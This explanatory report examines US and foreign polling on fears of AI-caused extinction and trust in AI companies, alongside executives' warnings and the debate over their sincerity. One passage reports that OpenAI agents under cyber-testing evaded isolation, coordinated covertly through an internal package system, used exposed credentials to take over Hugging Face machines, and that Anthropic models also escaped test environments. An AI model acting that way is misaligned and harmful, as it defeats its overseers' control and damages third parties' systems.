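# How the public judges AI companies that warn of human extinction while building the technology

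## What AI companies say about the danger, and why they say they build anyway

AI companies build the most capable general AI models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The heads of several of these companies have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, and all of them are still building it. Two of them said so before they ran an AI company.

The public can respond to this with fear, distrust or moral condemnation, which are easy to confuse. Someone can be afraid of AI and have no opinion of the firms that make it. Someone else can distrust the firms, much as people distrust banks, while thinking the talk of extinction is nonsense. A third person can think a company does wrong by exposing everybody to a danger it claims to believe in, even if they otherwise find it honest and competent.

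An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future; "extinction risk" covers only the first. The warnings are usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

The argument is that such a system could kill people without being malicious. Engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can yet adjust them to give the model a chosen goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A model may therefore come out of training with aims its makers did not intend. They can notice this in a weak model and try again, but in a model far more capable than they are, they may notice too late or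 not at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. Researchers call the task of making an AI's aims fit what people want "alignment". Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want an international halt, think developers are not on track to solve it in time.

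### The warnings up to 2023

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). The longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* shows he also wanted regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He compared AI developers to the man in the story who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

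Sam Altman was more explicit a few months later, writing in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had in mind a machine that is indifferent to people and wipes them out because they are in the way of its goal or because it could use their resources, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He allowed that humanity might not be able to survive the development of such a machine. He thought the machines were probably still some way off, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to be sure of that. Altman went on to run OpenAI, and Musk now runs xAI.

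For some years, such statements drew little public attention. That changed in 2023, after millions of people had started using chatbots. That March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

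They did sign the next statement, a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time and had not signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but Meta's leaders did not.

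The sentence is short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Roose that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries in private. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), also says that it can be hard to speak up about the most severe risks. Such a short statement left out any probability or date, and the signatories did not promise to do anything differently. A reader could take it as a reason for the companies to stop or as a request for government funding of safety research.

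Some executives have given numerical estimates elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that things go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That category is broader than extinction, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as his odds that everyone dies. The worry also extends beyond the companies. In a 2023 survey cited in the same paper, 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

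### The summer and autumn of 2026

Up to this point the warnings concerned machines that did not exist. In July 2026 the public heard about something that had already happened.

OpenAI was testing internally how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and tried to cut them off from the internet. Avcioglu (2026) describes what followed in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. The agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the isolation by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's research infrastructure. They turned an internal system for managing software packages into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction. Once online, they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face,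 a widely used AI platform, and combined them with flaws in that company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained full administrative control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

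Neither episode came close to killing anyone, and OpenAI stressed that the test conditions did not resemble its normal products. But it also used the phrase "warning shot". People polled that autumn could have read news reports of an AI slipping out of its makers' control, as well as predictions that it would happen.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that senior people who used measured language with the press expressed fear in private.

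Two of his former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, publicly backed him the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, personally estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks leads work there on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

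Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Coxon and Marks were mostly reporting what other people in the industry believe, and neither offered a survey or a named source. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he expected the pressure to do so to grow. Hubinger spoke for himself and gave a figure, but no calculation to support it. Axios urged its readers to take the warnings seriously but conceded that outsiders cannot validate them. Hubinger and Marks do show that people who lead safety work at a leading AI company are willing to say, under their own names and while employed there, that its line of work might kill everyone.

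Hubinger said that current models are not an extinction threat. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN the same, saying the worst today's models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

The posts reached well beyond the usual readership for AI safety. Fortune put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half. Axios' description is safer, since one person can account for several views. Senator Bernie Sanders stressed that "the very people building this technology" say it could threaten humanity's future. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous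 and frightening".

Within days Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk, but the older technology firms were generally much less supportive. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, dismissed the warnings as irresponsible and unscientific in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Taken literally, that estimate covers Coxon's deadline but not most of Hubinger's decade, though Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim* reports that he rejected the fear of extinction altogether. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown. A spokesperson said the company saw no need to choose between progress and safety, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring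 people is unnecessary’*. The split between older and newer firms is only approximate, since Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, supported the debate about safety, and Hassabis works for Google.

### The reasons the companies give

Anthropic gave its reasons in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The company wrote that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably. It said the research that might find a way has to use the most advanced models, because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods do not work at all on small models. OpenAI gave a different reason in its 2018 Charter. It said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how the technology turns out, because advocacy alone "would be insufficient".

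Each company also said when it would change course. Anthropic described a range of scenarios, depending on how hard safety turns out to be. In the most pessimistic one, it is impossible to control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job is to prove that control is impossible and raise the alarm. The company said it should assume it may be in that scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

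OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, a newer account of what guides the company. He writes instead that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

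People close to the companies often give a blunter reason, known as the replaceability argument, which is that someone less careful would build the technology if the companies didn't. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as convinced that "no one else will act responsibly", and that they must therefore build it themselves despite the risk. Musk has given a similar explanation for his part in the race, according to Scher and colleagues.

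All of these reasons compare what happens if the company builds with what happens if it doesn't. Such comparisons are typical of consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its expected results compared with those of the alternatives. People who aren't consequentialists can also find the comparison relevant, but those who think we may not do certain things to other people, even to prevent a worse result, will want further justification.

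Most people have read neither Anthropic's strategy nor OpenAI's Charter. They hear from the people selling AI that it could kill them. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios argued that almost every version of the industry's pitch now sounds suspicious. Its columnists wrote that many Americans who are told today's AI will transform their lives look at what they use it for and wonder what the fuss is about. They also guessed, with no polling to support it, that the obvious response to hearing that future AI could be vastly more powerful is "Then why are you racing to build it?"

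## How many people fear extinction from AI, and how far they trust the companies

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. This total is made up of 17% who chose "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate.

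Politics made less difference than one might expect. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump, although Trump has played the danger down as president. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". The groups differed at the next level down, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

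Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported an even higher number. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38% of respondents said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Most Americans therefore worry less about AI escaping its makers' control, the danger Coxon and Hubinger were warning about, than about people misusing it.

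### How the wording moves the answer

Many Americans already believed that AI was likely to destroy humanity before the September warnings. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought this somewhat or very likely. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

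Academic researchers have instead asked people for numerical probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) gave voters and AI researchers a slider from 0% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gave people at a Harvard book talk a choice of seven probability ranges.

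| Source | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults, YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
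| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 396 registered voters and 118 AI researchers, October 2023 | The likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction" | Voters rated existential risks likelier than researchers did |
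| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | The probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded | Median answer before the talk: 40–60% |

The word "concerned" gets the most agreement, but agreeing with it commits people to little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, given what would be lost. Agreeing with the phrase "could potentially threaten" commits people to even less, because almost anything could potentially happen.

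The format of a survey question can affect the answers as much as its wording. In March 2026, 80% of the 1,397 adults in an earlier Quinnipiac poll said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). At the turn of that month, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". The gap surely reflects the different formats rather than a fall in concern within a few weeks. Quinnipiac's respondents had to place themselves on a scale of concern. YouGov's could tick "cautious" instead, as 54% did, and could leave "concerned" blank without having a firm view on it.

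The two "likely" questions are harder to reconcile, since the first produced nearly twice the figure of the second. One was put to all adults and the other to registered voters. The outcomes they described also differed, and some people understand "destroy humanity" to include wrecking society but leaving plenty of survivors. People with only a mild suspicion can also choose "somewhat likely". Falling alarm is unlikely to explain the gap, because other measures of opinion about AI worsened over roughly the same period.

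When a poll uses a graded scale, the result depends heavily on which answers the reader counts. The 63% in the Politico poll falls to 37% without the people who answered "moderate", a term the poll didn't define. A one-in-three chance of losing a few hundred dollars might be a moderate risk, but some people would call even a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everybody severe.

The slider removes that ambiguity and adds a time limit, but its results need more caveats. The handle started at zero, which probably pulled some answers down. The 396 voters came from an online platform, and the researchers had to weight their answers so heavily to match the electorate that the sample gave about as much information as a random sample of 141 people (396 divided by a design effect of 2.8). For the expert survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning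 conferences, and 118 finished it. People with strong views in either direction may have been most likely to reply.

Across 18 scenarios, ranging from lost privacy to extinction, voters and researchers both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and damage higher than researchers did. The paper leaves open which group is wrong, since researchers may have an incentive to play down risks they are helping to create, and voters may be reacting to vivid and frightening scenarios.

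### Why agreeing in a poll is not a considered probability

A considered probability is one that a person would stand by after thinking about it. It has a time frame, fits with their other beliefs, and makes some difference to what they do. Answers to a one-line question show little of this. "Eventually", in the Politico poll, could mean 2030 or the year 3000, so a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity in a thousand years can honestly answer "almost certain" without being worried about it.

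The Argument's poll has the clearest sign that believing AI is likely to cause extinction is largely separate from people's other concerns. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. Yahoo's poll shows a milder form of this separation, since 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

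Jain concludes in his title that these voters "don't care", but the figures don't show that. A voter may think the danger is real but see nothing a politician could do about it, or may need to pay the rent first. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, a Los Angeles Times report on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody. He did not know where AI would end up and said he had no means of controlling it. His main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck. Someone like him could well sincerely answer "likely" in one survey and "jobs" in the next.

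Jobs come first when people choose from a longer list of fears. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. The second most common, at 56%, was cognitive dependency, meaning reliance on AI that weakens a person's own thinking. YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025 among people aged 16 and over, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Random error is tiny in a sample that large, so any serious error would come from the choice of questions or from differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Another reason for caution is that the sponsor sells AI.

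In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. People may agree that AI could cause extinction when a pollster suggests it, but not think of AI first when nuclear war is also listed.

People also know less about AI than their answers imply. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. The institute, a non-profit, is unlikely to have sought this finding, because it organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and has a stake in showing that the public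 wants one. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) likewise reports a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know.

Even with these limits, the polls show that tens of millions of Americans, across party lines and under several wordings of the question, are at least willing to agree that AI might destroy humanity. But it would be a mistake to say that "the public puts the chance of extinction at 63%", because 63% is a share of people and doesn't measure how likely any of them think extinction is.

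### What hearing the argument does: the Harvard study

Most people who answer these polls have never heard the full case that AI threatens human extinction, or a reply to it. A book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provided one of the few measurements of how people respond after hearing both. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had about 13 minutes for questions.

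People answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming, as instructed, that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room.

The audience was already alarmed beforehand, with an average estimate of 50.5%, which rose to 56.9% afterwards. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, a change that looks larger because the median can only move by whole bands. Of the individual estimates, 29 rose, 6 fell and 54 stayed the same.

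Familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the later differences seem to have arisen during the event. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Two of ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support a conclusion about experts.

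The study discloses most of its limits. People chose to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and some may have felt they ought to report more fear after listening to a speaker who plainly felt it. Soares gave the talk and also wrote up the results with one other person. Beyond these limits, the study had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard the opposite case first, and no second survey a month later to see if the change lasted. People were also asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when an hour of detailed argument may have changed how expert they felt.

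The paper treats the rise in confidence as a sign that people updated their beliefs. But being persuaded could equally make people feel more confident, whether or not the argument is sound. The safest conclusion is that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates, even when a moderator presents objections, but that most people's estimates don't change.

Results also depend on who answers. The same survey repeated the 2023 extinction statement word for word, and 93% of the audience agreed with it before Soares had spoken. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% in a national YouGov poll in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. They took their probability question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but that version did not tell people to assume that nothing would impede the companies.

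### How far people trust the companies

Distrust of AI companies' leaders is about as widespread as fear. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September how much trust people had in these leaders, 45% said none at all, 29% said not so much, 21% said some and 3% said a lot.

In the same survey, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, so between 47% and 73% must have given both answers. This suggests that roughly half the country, or more, both fears AI and distrusts the people making it. Many others may do only one of the two. Someone may distrust Altman because of what AI is doing to schools or electricity bills, for example, without ever having thought about extinction.

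Pollsters also ask about trust in several different things, which headlines tend to merge. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" here includes banks and supermarkets as well as AI companies. The March Quinnipiac poll asked about the technology itself, and 76% thought they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. The question most relevant to the companies' case for building AI is who should manage the risk. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues made people choose, about 26% of voters and 15% of AI researchers, who know the companies better, said the companies should manage most of it. More than half of each group preferred international treaties and organisations.

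In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. This is the closest any of the general polls comes to a moral judgement of what the companies do. But a person can want more safety work from a company without thinking that it wrongs anyone by building the technology.

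### Slower, but ahead of China

Americans want AI companies to slow down, by large margins and in nearly every wording of the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% bad. In the AP-NORC poll from the same autumn, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

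Support for stopping depends heavily on what stopping means:

- In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits, and 22% didn't know.
- In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% would stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow down.
- In the poll that YouGov ran for CBS from 16 to 18 September, very few wanted to stop AI altogether. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) is that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

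These results are compatible. A stop that ends once somebody has checked the systems is easier to accept than one with no end. The Politico question also had no middle option, so people who wanted AI to go slower had to choose between a pause and carrying on. The 48% does not measure support for a permanent halt.

Most people in the CBS poll also said that the US must develop AI faster than China does. This conflicts with their wish to slow down only if slowing down would make the US lose its lead. Some respondents probably do hold contradictory views, but others may want both countries to slow down while the US stays ahead, or may think that careful work is how to win.

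Most people choose safety over speed when a poll makes them pick one. Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important for the US, and 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording of both questions favors safety a little, because few people will say they oppose being responsible or careful. AP-NORC avoided this by asking people to rate each aim separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

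Many Americans also think the US has already lost its lead in AI to China. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from June, 31% of men and 41% of women said China was more advanced, while 18% of men and 7% of women said the US was.

These answers are relevant to the replaceability argument, which assumes that a rival will build the technology anyway. Few of the polls tested whether people accept that reasoning, but one respondent to the AP-NORC poll rejected it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah schoolteacher who uses AI in her work, told the Associated Press she could not see why America has to do something just because China is doing it.

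A University of Maryland study (2025) came closer than an ordinary poll to showing what people think after hearing both sides. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. The results concern regulation in general and have no bearing on how likely extinction is, but they suggest that people can still want restraint after hearing the case against it.

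### What changed, and what the September warnings can explain

Pollsters did not ask most of the extinction questions with the same wording before and after September, so their answers can't be compared to measure change. They did repeat broader questions about AI.

In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September, so the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which both happened between the two polls, had no visible effect on this measure. Concern had also grown on other questions before the summer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share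 who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The Straits Times gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points. The margin for a change between two polls of that size is about 4 points, so chance alone could account for the rise.

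In Gallup's series, which is the longest, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Young adults account for much of the rise. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 27% in 2024 and 47% in 2026. The share in that age group with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI grew from 29% to 41% in a single year.

So most of the public's unease predated the September warnings, though the warnings may have made it more prominent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which is a lot of attention for a dispute that had mostly interested specialists. It is unknown whether the warnings raised belief in extinction. The Argument found 27% in June and Politico found 63% in September, but they asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that belief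 rose.

Rutgers University found overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest essentially unchanged at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI, however, dropped from 41% to 35% in the Gallup survey between 2025 and 2026. Having a president who champions AI might improve voters' opinion of the technology but not of the firms that sell it, though neither survey tested that explanation.

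### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls are American, and other countries differ both in what pollsters ask and in what people think. The recent British evidence is about the companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants. The British 60% and the American 74% aren't directly comparable, because dislike is less specific than the distrust Quinnipiac measured.

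In a newer poll, the science site Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field questioned 1,800 adults in Russia online between 3 and 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Of those polled, 18% said definitely justified, 41% said rather justified, and 31% said exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the total for the first two answers as "more than 60%", but they add up to 59%. In the usual argument, losing control of AI is a step towards extinction, but people can easily believe that humans could lose control without believing that extinction would follow.

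The two countries show opposite age patterns. In Russia, 49% of adults under 30 considered the fear justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In America, adults under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI than people aged 60 and over, according to AP-NORC, and Gallup found that their opinion of AI worsened fastest. Young people in both countries have grown up with much the same technology, so neither youth nor familiarity with AI can by itself explain who fears it.

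## Whether people take the warnings as sincere

People who distrust AI companies can disagree about whether the warnings are sincere, and a poll that measures only trust doesn't distinguish between them. One person might think Altman talks about extinction to sell chatbots, while another thinks he means every word and is appalled that he keeps building AI.

Whether the warnings are sincere affects what the companies can be blamed for. If the warnings are a sales pitch, the companies are deceiving the public, but they aren't knowingly risking anyone's life, because they don't believe in the danger. If the warnings are sincere, the companies are being honest about a danger they continue to create. So people who believe the companies may have reason to judge them more harshly than people who don't.

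### Four ways to hear a warning

Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies is sincere, but considers them reckless. In law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The best evidence for this reading is what the builders say, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It is harder to show that the risk is unjustifiable, since the companies claim that building is the safer course.

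David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a more forgiving account in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. He called the idea that the warnings are a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because worries about extinction are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In his view, the chief executives are desperate because they expect to build something that scares them within a few years. He thinks they would like to see the race defused but generally don't believe anything can do it. Krueger thinks they are wrong, because the race would slow sharply if nobody could get the chips and energy for it.

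The joint calls in September for a slower pace fit Krueger's account well. But being trapped in a race is a weak excuse for people who helped to create it, and each company that entered to make the race safer also gave the others one more competitor. Krueger didn't think the race explained everything. He also mentioned the money, and people in the industry who would like AI to replace humanity.

Academic critics saw the extinction statement as marketing as soon as it came out in May 2023. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said it looked like "a media stunt". She thought the statement made the technology seem far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms the technology was already causing, such as exploitative work and polluted information. Sasha Luccioni, who worked at Hugging Face, called the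 statement a misdirection that suited the companies' business model.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university as Bender, explained the commercial logic of such warnings in Undark that year. If AI is powerful enough to wipe out humanity, businesses that don't adopt it will fear being left behind, and governments will fear losing to China. Talking about a distant catastrophe also costs a company much less than fixing a biased or error-prone product.

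AI executives also doubt each other's sincerity. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool it considered too powerful for wider release, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it.

Some critics also suspect companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. LeCun has been one of the loudest to say so, and Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of the argument that companies are stirring up fear for their own ends. Companies might want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't, or they might want lawmakers to worry about remote catastrophes and leave today's products alone. Calo meant the second, and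 expected action on extinction to amount to vague white papers and workshops.

Altman's behaviour fits Calo's version better. In the week before he signed the extinction statement, he threatened to "cease operations" in the European Union over its AI Act, which would have required summaries of copyrighted training data. OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would have had less reason to oppose the bill, though it might have been waiting for rules it had written itself.

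### Testing the marketing reading

Most of the executives with the most AI to sell play down the danger, which suggests that talk of extinction doesn't help sell it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. These remarks are old, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang was still blaming "doomers" for the public's hostility in January 2026, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, and he and Amazon took the same position that September.

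Zuckerberg seems to have thought Musk's warnings were bad for business. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone them down. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

This comparison is imperfect because the firms have different needs. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry and doesn't need warnings of extinction to get attention. A young company that has to raise billions and recruit scientists for a product it hasn't built yet gains more from seeming close to a hugely consequential technology.

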